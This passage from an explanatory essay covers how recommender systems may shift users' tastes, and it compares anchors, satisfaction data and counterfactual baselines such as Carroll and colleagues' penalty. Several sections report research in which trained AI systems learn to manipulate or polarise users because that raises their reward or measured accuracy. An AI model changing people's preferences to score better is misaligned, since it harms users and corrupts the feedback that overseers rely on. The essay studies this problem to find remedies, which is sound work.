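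The researchers first tested this on a simple task, in which a program had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero. Zero is the best guess for both if the program doesn't influence them. But the researchers designed the task so that a guess above 0.5 for one number stopped the other from varying, which made the other easy to predict from then on. A program trained in the ordinary way learned to guess zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with altered copies of the best. With this addition, programs often learned to guess above 0.5, because copies that happened to do so had lower errors by the time of the comparison.

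Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that affected both its users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. It also changed the user base more at the same level of accuracy. Losing users can raise accuracy without altering anyone's taste. Suppose a service predicts Mara's picks correctly 90% of the time and her neighbour's only 60%, for an average of 75%. If the neighbour leaves, the average rises to 90%.

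Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2023) call a related problem user tampering. In their simulation, a program recommended political content and learned from its success over a series of recommendations. It learned to polarise the simulated users early on, because this made its later recommendations succeed more reliably.

These results show what certain training methods can produce if tastes respond to recommendations. Both simulations assume that they do, as the earlier models of changing tastes did, so they aren't evidence that a real platform has made its users more predictable. They do show why a company shouldn't be reassured by rising prediction accuracy, since accuracy would also rise if the recommender were harming users by making their tastes more predictable.

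Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that a program that changed its users would not be there later to benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender. They wanted to remove the reward for changing people rather than train systems to keep preferences fixed, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. Removing the reward still leaves room for the ordinary changes of taste that defenders of present preferences rightly want to protect.

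### Preference, choice and welfare

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the usual justification for recommenders lacks a coherent foundation. Researchers commonly say that a recommender estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to recommend items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a claim about welfare, because it assumes that an outcome is better for people the more it satisfies their preferences. They find that researchers lack the coherent account of preference, choice and welfare needed to support this claim, and instead allude to old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since overturned.

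The missing account matters because the justification seems to work only if "preference" changes its meaning halfway through. If Mara's preference is whatever her behaviour reveals, then a recommender can learn it, but the justification gives no reason to think that satisfying it is good for her. The man who watched clips at eleven at night when he needed to sleep revealed a preference in this sense too. If her preference is instead what she would want with a clear head and the relevant facts, then satisfying it probably is good for her, but her clicks are no longer reliable evidence of it.

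A defender could fairly reply that this demands too much theory for single recommendations to someone with a settled taste. Restaurants feed people well without an account of welfare, and in many everyday cases the two meanings pick out the same thing. If Mara wants a comedy tonight and the service finds a funny one, there is little to argue about. The reply is much weaker when her taste has changed, because different things would satisfy her old and new preferences, and a theory based only on satisfying preferences must then specify which ones to satisfy.

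### Whether retention and satisfaction data can fill the gap

Whatever standard a service adopts, it still needs accurate predictions to meet it. If the service honoured Mara's original request for documentaries, it would have to predict which of ten thousand she would enjoy, and if it predicted badly she would get dull ones. Milano and colleagues count inaccurate recommendations as an immediate harm to the user. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, accept that accurate predictions don't by themselves improve people's lives, and propose to keep prediction and use it to improve social welfare. But the standard determines what the service should predict, which may be Mara's opinion of a film the next morning rather than her next tap.

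A more ambitious reply is that companies already collect better evidence than clicks. One argument in the discussion that the Netflix engineer joined was that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing. If people pay only for what they want, a company trying to keep its subscribers should end up giving them what they want. Paying for another month is also a more considered decision than tapping on a clip.

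*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a way to test this argument. It describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might be right. The paper's mathematical model gives a user of an online platform two decision-makers, a thoughtful one that looks ahead and an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

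After each item there is a probability q that the thoughtful self still wants more. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and the time spent on it would have been worth W elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

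length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the thoughtful self wanted. The second covers the items that followed only because the user couldn't stop. Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8, so that the thoughtful self wants five items on average, and let the company make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
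|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The company sees visits double in length while the user's net benefit falls to zero. If p rises further, the thoughtful self expects a loss and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some people with very high engagement suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises the length of visits always leaves the user with no net benefit.

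Longer visits can also be better for users. If p stays at 0 and the company makes its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9, visits again grow from five items to ten, and this time the benefit doubles from 5 to 10. A ten-item visit can therefore have a benefit of 10 or of zero, and the company can't tell which from the length of visits alone.

Retention does little better in this model, because the user in every row of the table keeps coming back. Her return shows that she expects the visit to be no worse than her alternatives, which is roughly the minimal standard proposed to the Netflix engineer. It doesn't show whether the benefit is 5 or close to zero. The company could learn from a wave of cancellations that something had gone wrong, but only after the benefit was gone. Real subscribers may also be worse informed than the user in the model, who correctly foresees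 how long she will get stuck, and some will keep paying for a service that leaves them worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which a defender of spontaneous pleasure could reject. Their model also leaves out changes in the user's tastes over time, which would make retention harder to interpret. Once Mara comes to like clips, she has more reason to keep subscribing to a service full of them, so the change would look like a success in the subscription figures however it came about.

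Surveys are more promising, since they can separate cases that look identical in a log. Someone who hate-watched a video can say so, and someone who feels she wasted an evening can give it one star. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of survey data could help a platform learn which of its content resembles chips and which resembles salad. Few people answer surveys, and those who have already left the service are missed. Still, a company that used surveys well could learn a good deal about whether it was serving its users' current preferences.

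Satisfaction scores can't show whether it was good for Mara to acquire her current taste. Suppose she rates her evenings of clips nine out of ten. If the service had steered her towards documentaries instead, she might have grown fonder of those and given them nine out of ten too. And if engineers trained the recommender to raise her score over several months, it could succeed by giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy. Krueger and colleagues warn that this risk arises whenever a system learns from human feedback, since changing what people want is one way to get better ratings from them.

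## Judging by declared or earlier tastes

A service may have produced the taste it now satisfies. One remedy is to judge the service by a taste it could not have produced, such as the liking for documentaries that Mara declared at sign-up. A fixed reference like this is called an anchor, and it can be something the user said, something she did, or an instruction she gave.

### Three kinds of anchor

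Mara's declared preference is how she described herself when the service asked her, in the categories the company offered, while she wasn't watching anything. If the form listed documentaries, drama and comedy but had no box for short, silly things, her tick is little evidence of whether she likes clips. She may also have described the person she hoped to be, or the person others wanted her to be. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. If someone had asked her at eighteen what she wanted to do, she might have sincerely answered "law".

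Mara's historical preference is the taste shown by what she did in an earlier period. Suppose the 60% figure for her first weeks comes from thirty choices, eighteen of them documentaries. With so few choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so the service can't rule out that she slightly preferred clips all along. New users also try things out, and Mara was already choosing from lists the recommender had put together, so her early behaviour is not quite a record of her taste before exposure.

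A standing instruction is meant to govern later choices. Mara might have told the service to show her no more than two clips on a weeknight, even if she kept tapping on them. She would then be deciding how the company should treat her, whereas her tick on the form gave it information and left it to decide what to do. Her instruction can be a mistake from the start if she misjudged what her evenings would be like or how strict a rule she could bear.

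### The case for an anchor

A recommender trained on Mara's clicks or satisfaction can score higher by changing her, as the simulations of shifting users showed, but it can't change what she ticked in January. An anchor set before she used the service can't be a product of the system being judged, although other services may have been shaping her tastes for years.

An anchor also stays the same however things turn out. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't, so his later preferences count against either choice. Mara has the opposite problem, since she might come to like either clips or documentaries, depending on which the service showed her. Her January request at least favours one of them.

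A record of what Mara asked for also gives her a claim against the company. If a decorator paints a kitchen green after the owner asked for blue, the owner can complain even if she might grow to like green. Similarly, the company has to explain why it departed from Mara's recorded request, or show that she released it from that request. Without the record, it can answer any complaint by pointing to her latest clicks.

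People sometimes want their earlier decisions to prevail over their later wishes. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the standard example. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his pleas. Elster calls this binding oneself, or precommitment. A person makes a decision now to raise the chance of carrying out another decision later, and does it by setting something in motion in the outside world, not just by making a private resolution. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the everyday example of putting the alarm clock across the room so that one has to get out of bed to turn it off.

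By Elster's definition, Mara's tick on the sign-up form binds nobody. Her limit on clips would, provided that the service enforced it.

### An experiment with screen-time limits

The phone experiment mentioned earlier tested whether ordinary people want to bind themselves in this way. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe it in *Digital Addiction*, the working paper behind the 2022 article. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention phone use. For twelve weeks in 2020, everyone had an app that logged their screen time, and a random 60% could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When an app reached its limit, it closed. Of the participants who could set limits, some could extend their time at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and a fifth couldn't extend it at all.

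Of the participants offered limits, 89% at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and most kept them to the end. Combined use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. The reduction was still 19 minutes in the final week, so the novelty of the tool probably doesn't explain it. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

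The take-up probably overstates how many people would set limits without help. Only 23% had said beforehand that they were moderately or very interested in limits, and the researchers then walked participants through setting them. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. They also cite Carrera and colleagues (2021), who found that people may accept such devices to please the experimenter or because they haven't thought clearly. That is less likely here because use of the limits continued for twelve weeks. A smaller experiment by Hoong (2021) also found signs that people had trouble controlling their phone use.

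Allcott, Gentzkow and Song returned to the subject in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), which draws on the same experiment and so is not an independent replication. They point out that short video has grown dramatically since 2020, which could make the problem larger or different today. The limits in the experiment covered only time, so nobody tried to constrain what they would come to like, which is Mara's question.

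### Lock-in, ignorance and ideals

The most serious danger of an anchor is lock-in, holding a person to an earlier preference after she has good reason to change it. Mara might have discovered that some short films are brilliant. A service that still judged itself by her January preference for documentaries would count that change as harm.

Even a rule that people set for themselves can lock them in. Allcott and colleagues describe a trade-off: a limit people can't relax may trap them in a choice they regret, or drive them to abandon the tool, while one they can relax instantly may hardly constrain them. A short delay is a possible compromise. If the temptation passes within a few minutes, a decision made after the delay will be closer to what the person wants on the whole. But a delay works only against impulses. A taste that has changed over six months will still be there in twenty minutes,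 so a delay that short can't show whether Mara should keep to her old rule.

People also can't ask for what they don't yet know they like. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". If both services had shown her only what she requested, she would probably have missed these prompts. This problem is worse for younger users. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have well-formed long-run preferences about social media. If so, a taste declared at thirteen would be a poor standard for judging what someone watches at eighteen.

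A declaration may also express an ideal that the person doesn't want to live by. The limits in the phone experiment, if strictly kept, would have cut participants' earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The actual fall was less than half as large, mainly because people extended their time, and about half of the time they saved went to other apps on the phone. This could mean that the limits expressed what people wanted and temptation got in the way, or that people set stricter limits than they really wanted. Participants with limits did report a smaller gap between their actual and ideal phone use, so they wanted at least part of the ideal. A more radical doubt, discussed later, is whether declarations reflect anything stable at all.

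### Does an abandoned wish still count?

Suppose Mara did want documentaries when she said she did, but no longer does. Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying a desire that a person has given up does her any good.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was strongly against selling until recently, but is now mildly in favour. If her preferences count in proportion to their strength, regardless of when she had them, Tom should keep the house, because her old opposition was stronger than her current support. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it counter-intuitive to frustrate what she wants now for the sake of what she used to want.

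Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that a past desire can be satisfied even though it no longer exists. He uses Richard Brandt's view that a desire is fulfilled when the desired event occurs. For example, someone may want to give money to Oxfam next year, even if he has turned selfish by then. If the money goes to Oxfam, he gets what he wanted.

Brandt thought that desires which change make a poor measure of a person's good. In his example, a six-year-old wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If he no longer wants the ride when he turns fifty, hardly anyone would say he has a reason to take it. R. M. Hare's principle of prudence in *Moral Thinking* (1981) has the same result. Under it, people should satisfy what they want now for the present, and what they will want at each later time for that time. A wish in January about July therefore doesn't count in July if the person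 has dropped it by then.

Derek Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that aren't makes the question harder. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon, for example, wants to only if he still feels like it by then. But in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit says that when he was young he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to. Mara's wish for documentaries was probably conditional, because she wanted them for enjoyment and they no longer give her much. But suppose she had also wanted not to become someone who can't sit through a long film. That wish would have been about her future tastes, so it would make little sense for it to lapse as soon as they changed.

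Unconditional desires don't settle the dispute. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a 2013 Oxford Podcasts talk, accepts the distinction but still argues that fulfilling past desires adds nothing to well-being. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that it does add something. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, took an intermediate position, holding that past commitments bind a person less as her psychological connections to her earlier self weaken. On that view, Mara's six-month-old request would keep nearly all of whatever force it had, and a request from her childhood would keep much less.

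Dale Dorsey has recently argued, roughly, that people owe cooperation to the projects of their past selves because they expect their future selves to cooperate with their present projects. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) rejects this argument but agrees that the past can matter. It holds that honouring a sunk cost is irrational, but that an earlier effort isn't a sunk cost if the person can still change what it contributed to her life. If Mara had spent a year watching documentaries to prepare for a course in marine biology, giving up now might turn that year into a false start. If she watched them to relax, she has no project to abandon, and neither argument gives her old taste much weight.

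Dorsey has a second argument that bears more directly on recommenders. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, recounts Dorsey's case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or she can take a pill that will make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks she would be imprudent to take the pill, even though she would be just as well off afterwards. Her later preference for being a pilot can't be a reason to take the pill, because she will have that preference only if she takes it. Similarly, if Mara would enjoy clips after watching them for six months, that would not be a reason to give her six months of them.

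Heathwood replies with a variant in which Faith would come to prefer a pilot's life just by thinking a little longer. Dorsey's principle implies that she should stop thinking and become an astronaut, which seems wrong. Heathwood suspects that the original case seems persuasive because of three distractions: most people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. To remove them, he describes a man choosing between white and grey paint for his house. The man prefers white, would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and will be happy with either. Heathwood says it makes no difference which he chooses.

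The same distractions could affect judgements about Mara. Documentaries seem worthier than clips, she asked for them first, and a recommender can sound like a pill. Heathwood's reply shows that a taste isn't bad for her merely because she or the company caused it, but it doesn't give the company a reason to prefer clips. If she would be equally content either way, her request can break the tie, because she loses nothing if the company does what she asked. Breaking a tie is a much weaker role than overruling a taste she now has.

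### Target or alarm

The objections so far assume that the service treats the anchor as a target, so it does worse the further Mara moves from it. The anchor can also serve as an alarm. When Mara moves away from it, someone checks what happened, without assuming that the change was bad.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call a user's initial preferences a "very crude" baseline and propose flagging any departure from them as potentially problematic. They also include distance from initial preferences, along with other terms, in a training penalty. But they say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which is what minimizing this distance alone would produce. Such a system could manipulate people to stop them from changing.

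Treating Mara's old taste as a target is justified only if that taste has authority over her present one, and for ordinary entertainment the case for that is weak. If the service uses her old taste as an alarm, it only has to provide some evidence that something has changed. Even Brandt's fifty-year-old could reasonably ask when and why he stopped liking roller coasters.

The lock-in objection largely disappears, because Mara can answer that she likes her new taste and carry on. Most of the objection from ignorance disappears too, since the service can still show her things she never asked for. The problem of ideals remains. If she exaggerated her love of documentaries at sign-up, the alarm will go off even though her tastes haven't changed, and she may exaggerate again when the service asks her about it. One needless question does little harm, but many would teach her to dismiss the useful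 one.

A standing instruction is different, because the user intended it as a target. The service should enforce Mara's limit on clips even on nights when she would rather it didn't. She must be able to cancel the limit so that she isn't locked in, but perhaps only from the following week. *Remaining True to Ourselves* defends a similar balance in the care of patients whose minds have been severely impaired. It argues that a person's past values can bear on his present interests, but that neither his past nor his present perspective has exclusive authority.

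### Mara's anchors in use

Suppose the service regularly offers Mara even pairs, one documentary beside one clip, on free evenings when she is using her own account. She picks the documentary 60% of the time at first, then 52%, 44%, 35%, 24%, 15% and 10% in the following months.

The service could treat 60% as a target for what it shows or as a target for her taste, though she has asked for neither. In the first case, by the sixth month six of every ten items on her screen are documentaries, although she would choose the clip nine times in ten. She scrolls past most of the documentaries or cancels her subscription. In the second case, the service starts trying in the second month to restore her interest in documentaries.

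If an alarm were set to go off when the figure fell 20 points below the start, the service would contact Mara in the third month, well before the change was complete. The alarm has to compare each month with the original figure, because her taste never moves by more than 11 points in a single month. An alarm that compared each month with the one before would never go off as the figure fell from 60% to 10%. The service should replace the original figure with a newer one only when Mara has considered the change and accepted it.

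The service could tell Mara that she asked for documentaries in January but now mostly picks clips, and ask whether she would like more of either. Brown recommends survey questions of this kind, which tell users what pattern the system has found and let them respond. Allcott and colleagues suggest listening for whether a feature entertains people in a way that makes them want to allow themselves more of it in future, or makes them want to restrict themselves. If Mara says she is looking forward to a month of clips, the service can take 35% as her new anchor. If she wants fewer next month but expects to keep tapping on them, it can offer her a limit.

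Mara may not reply, since many users ignore the controls platforms already provide. If she does, she will already have started to prefer clips, so it is debatable whether her answer should settle the matter.

The alarm also detects only changes in taste. Another viewer might sign up asking for clips and still pick them nine times in ten five years later, because the service rarely showed her anything else. Left to herself, she might have moved on to documentaries within a year, but the alarm would not go off because her taste would still match her anchor.

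## Judging by how tastes would have changed without the recommender

With a counterfactual baseline, we compare a user with the person she would have become under a different recommender or none. This lets us detect when a service has kept her taste from changing, which we can't do with an anchor. The service may have had this effect on the viewer who still picks clips after five years.

### The case for asking what would have happened anyway

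People's tastes change for reasons unrelated to software. Suppose Mara used to pick documentaries 60% of the time on free evenings, but her new job leaves her tired enough that she would now pick them 40% of the time even without the service. With the service, she picks them 10% of the time. With an anchor, we would attribute the whole 50-point fall to the service, including the 20 points caused by her job, whereas with a counterfactual baseline we would attribute only the other 30.

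We usually assign responsibility by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A doctor can't take credit for curing a cold that would have cleared up by itself in a week. This baseline also leaves Mara free to change, since a service has no reason to win her back to documentaries she would have given up anyway.

Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems distrust fixed starting points for a similar reason. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that other people and the environment keep changing things, so a system penalised for any departure from the starting state has an incentive to undo those changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) demonstrated this interference in a test environment. A common alternative is the inaction baseline, the state things would have reached if the system had done nothing.

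### Calculating a taste that nobody had

Carroll and colleagues turned this idea into something engineers could calculate. They represent a person's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, or vector, uₜ, and the item she picks as another vector, xₜ. The item's value to her is the product of the two:

r(uₜ) = uₜ · xₜ

In their simulation, each vector is an arrow of length 1 on a circle, so the value depends only on the angle between taste and item. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Someone whose taste points to 130° gets a value of 0.64 from an item at 80° and −0.77 from an item at 270°.

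Engineers next learn how tastes change from records of the lists people saw and the items they picked. They train a neural network to estimate someone's next tastes from her history, as a set of probabilities. A separate formula, the choice model, uses those tastes and a list to calculate the chance that she picks each item. The engineers adjust the network until the predicted picks match the real ones.

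Engineers can then test a recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender offers a list to a simulated person, the model samples her pick, and the engineers add that pick to her history and repeat. They average many runs to forecast her tastes. For someone who already uses the service, another network estimates her initial tastes from her picks, and a further one predicts how those tastes would have changed under a different recommender.

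Carroll and colleagues compare the forecasts with "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change from a person's initial preferences. Another is the natural preference shift, which is how tastes would develop if the person were omniscient, able to reach and take in all the content there is. Since no such person can supply data, they substitute someone who receives random recommendations. Random lists are still short, but no recommender steers what goes into them.

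To measure how far a recommender's effect departs from a safe shift, they take the items the person actually picked and value them twice, once by her actual tastes and once by the tastes she would have had:

D = sum over t of the average of [xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

If a clip is worth 0.9 to Mara now and would have been worth 0.3 to her under the baseline, that evening adds 0.6. This measure isn't an ordinary distance, because an item midway between the two tastes is worth the same to both and gives zero however far apart they are. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could replace it.

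Finally, they subtract these distances from the engagement that the recommender is trained to maximise. Write u₀ for initial tastes, uₜʳⁿᵈ for tastes under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ for the sizes of the two penalties. The target at each step becomes:

r(uₜ) − ν₁[r(uₜ) − r(u₀)] − ν₂[r(uₜ) − r(uₜʳⁿᵈ)] = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜʳⁿᵈ)

Carroll and colleagues set both penalties to a third, which makes the target the average of three values: what the item is worth to the person as she is, as she was, and as she would have been without the recommender.

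### Ten thousand simulated histories

Nobody can observe real users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes they knew. Tastes were represented as points on a circle, and the users began near 130°. They tended to pick items that suited them, with some randomness, but they chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80° and especially near 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from users who choose less randomly, so moving their tastes towards those points increases engagement. The users' tastes also shifted towards whatever they expected to see next, because it is convenient to like what is coming. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train the model.

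With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. Carroll and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, to produce a recommender that maximised engagement over all the steps. It pushed users' tastes to near 270°, on the other side of the circle. A myopic recommender, which maximised only the next response, pushed them the same way but less strongly.

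The table gives the total value of the items users picked. In these runs the researchers used an "oracle", meaning that training and scoring had access to the simulated users' true tastes and the rules by which those tastes changed.

| Recommender | By present tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
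| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner has the highest engagement, but if its users' tastes had developed under random recommendations, they would, on balance, have disliked the items they picked. The distance D is the engagement score minus the natural score, and it is 8.58 for this recommender and 0.71 for the penalised version.

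The penalised recommender's high total is weak evidence that the metric is good, because the researchers trained the recommender on the same three values they then added up. The shifts they considered worrying when they plotted them also scored poorly, which is better evidence. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it unprompted. The penalised recommender's items also suited users' original tastes (6.21) better than their present ones (5.28), a mild form of lock-in that comes from including initial tastes in the target.

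A real company would have no oracle, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise with the learned model. The estimated scores still ranked the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one, but they were much less accurate for the unpenalised one. When the researchers trained both in simulation, the penalised recommender's true natural score was 4.43 and its estimated score was 4.41. The unpenalised recommender's true score was −1.83 and its estimated score was +1.48. A likely reason for the larger error is that the unpenalised recommender took users into situations that were rare in the training records, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge can spoil the estimates. A company that compared the two recommenders would still have chosen correctly, but one that approved any recommender with a positive score would have wrongly approved the unpenalised one.

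### From simulated users to real ones

If tastes respond to recommendations roughly as they did in the simulation, engineers can use ordinary logs to learn how recommendations shift tastes, and then train a recommender to shift them less. The simulation doesn't show whether real recommenders shift people's tastes in this way. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and they note that not every real setting has this property.

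The simulation made the task easier than it would be on a real platform. In half of the training records, the recommender had served the same mix as the random feed 80% of the time, so the training data included a good deal of the baseline the model was supposed to reproduce. The simulated users had to pick something from every list and couldn't leave. The researchers also supplied the model of how users choose. Their estimates held up when that model was moderately wrong, but real choices can mislead in ways no simple formula covers, as with the viewer who always stops at videos she considers a waste of time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" are whatever drives behaviour at the moment, which makes them a poor guide to what someone wants in the long run.

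### What stands in for no recommender

A random feed also influences people, and it can make them give up on a service. Using it as the baseline can therefore mean measuring the tastes of people who are about to leave. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, simulated 1,000 users who could leave. With random recommendations, they clicked on 17% of items, and all of them had left by the eightieth item. With a simple recommender that learned each user's favourite kind of content and kept serving it, they clicked on 61%, and a fifth of them left. The random feed barely changed users' political beliefs, partly because Sparr assumed that people wouldn't trust a platform that showed them random things.

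Random selection also reproduces the mix of items the company stocks. If Mara's service has fourteen clips for every documentary, a random feed will be about 93% clips, and any taste for clips she develops from it will count as natural.

In debates about social media, the usual alternative to a recommender is a chronological feed. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, point out that a chronological feed isn't neutral, because it rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item in order of arrival would be useless. They also consider a textbook algorithm and the platform's own previous version, and conclude that none of these is an obviously natural or impartial comparison. When Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of its users on the chronological one, which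 gave it a real comparison group. Stray and colleagues say this is an exception, and that researchers usually have to simulate the alternative.

Turning the recommender off afterwards doesn't recover the baseline. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) instead compares programs that replicate real users' viewing with "counterfactual" bots, in order to separate the algorithm's effect from what users were looking for. This method can show what users would have watched without the recommender, but not what they would have come to like, because bots have no tastes to change.

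The comparison also depends on whether the recommender is removed for one person or for everyone. If only Mara had a chronological feed, other people would still write posts to suit the algorithm. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that chronological feeds consistently reduce the segregation of debate, an effect that is evident only when the whole system is studied. Gauthier and colleagues, who measured individuals, had found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

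Without the service, Mara would still have seen clips that friends sent and advertisers promoted, and she would probably have joined a rival service. Suppose every rival would also have brought her down to about 10% documentaries. Compared with any of them, her own service has made almost no difference, and the same would be true of each rival and its users. The industry could then change everyone's tastes without any company in it counting as responsible. Comparing Mara with someone who used none of these services would avoid that result, but there may be hardly any such people to observe.

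### When the baseline is the worse path

Even a perfectly known baseline might be a bad one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Similarly, if a lonely teenager was drifting into forums that encourage self-harm and a recommender drew him towards a climbing club, the metric would count his new interest as a departure from the baseline.

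A penalty could lead a system to undo its own good work. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls. If the robot is also penalized for any difference from a world without it, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. *Low impact agency* notes that a system compared with the world in which it never acted should reverse its past effects as far as possible, regardless of the harm this does. A recommender penalized in this way would try to make Mara stop liking clips.

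One way to remove the incentive is to compare each action with what would happen if the system did nothing at that step, starting from the current situation. The recommender would then be penalised for each new push towards clips but would gain nothing by pushing Mara back. The drawback is that it might also gain nothing by repairing damage it had already done.

The most fundamental objection is that a difference from the baseline shows only that the recommender caused a change, and people welcome some of the changes that others cause in them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes this objection to Carroll and colleagues. One of Ashton and Franklin dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that taught him to enjoy them would move his tastes well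 away from the baseline, but in a direction he wants. One that kept his tastes the same would score perfectly but leave him with a dislike he doesn't want. Ashton and Franklin conclude that "Causal analysis alone won't cut it", and that a recommender also needs to learn what people want their preferences to be.

### A reason to look more closely

Carroll and colleagues answer much of this. They treat a large departure from their list of safe shifts as a reason to investigate further, and they don't claim that natural shifts are good or that other shifts are bad. The list is deliberately incomplete, and they expect it to count against some harmless recommenders. They say they don't know what good shifts are, but they expect things not to go too badly if a system stays close to shifts they trust.

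Like an anchor, the metric is easier to defend as a way to flag changes for review than as something to train against. If it flags the mushroom recommender, a reviewer can find that its users are pleased and allow it. A training penalty discourages every departure from the baseline, including the welcome ones, and nobody reviews the recommendations that the system has learned not to make. Penalising departures also makes sense only if the baseline is tolerable, and in the teenager's case it isn't. Carroll's later work on changing reward functions addresses how to choose among standards when the person's own standards are changing.

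Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a counterfactual for the more modest purpose of removing the reward for changing people's tastes without penalising change itself. During training, they would value each recommendation by the tastes the user would have had if the system had taken some default action. If the service had given Mara a taste for clips, it would earn no extra credit for satisfying that taste.

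This avoids having to decide which tastes are desirable, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still change tastes as a side effect. They consider their method safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since the myopic recommender had no incentive to change future tastes, yet tastes still ended up 3.70 from the natural ones. Someone also has to pick the default action, which is again a choice of baseline.

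### Mara against four baselines

Suppose the company has randomly assigned other new users who resembled Mara at sign-up to different feeds, and after six months offers everyone even pairs of one clip and one documentary on free evenings. It also persuades a rival to run the same test. Mara picks the documentary 10% of the time, as do users like her on the ordinary recommender. The figures for the other groups are invented:

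| Baseline | Documentaries picked after six months | Difference from Mara |
|---|---|---|
| An even mix of clips and documentaries | 40% | 30 points |
| The company's previous recommender | 30% | 20 points |
| Random selection from the company's stock | 22% | 12 points |
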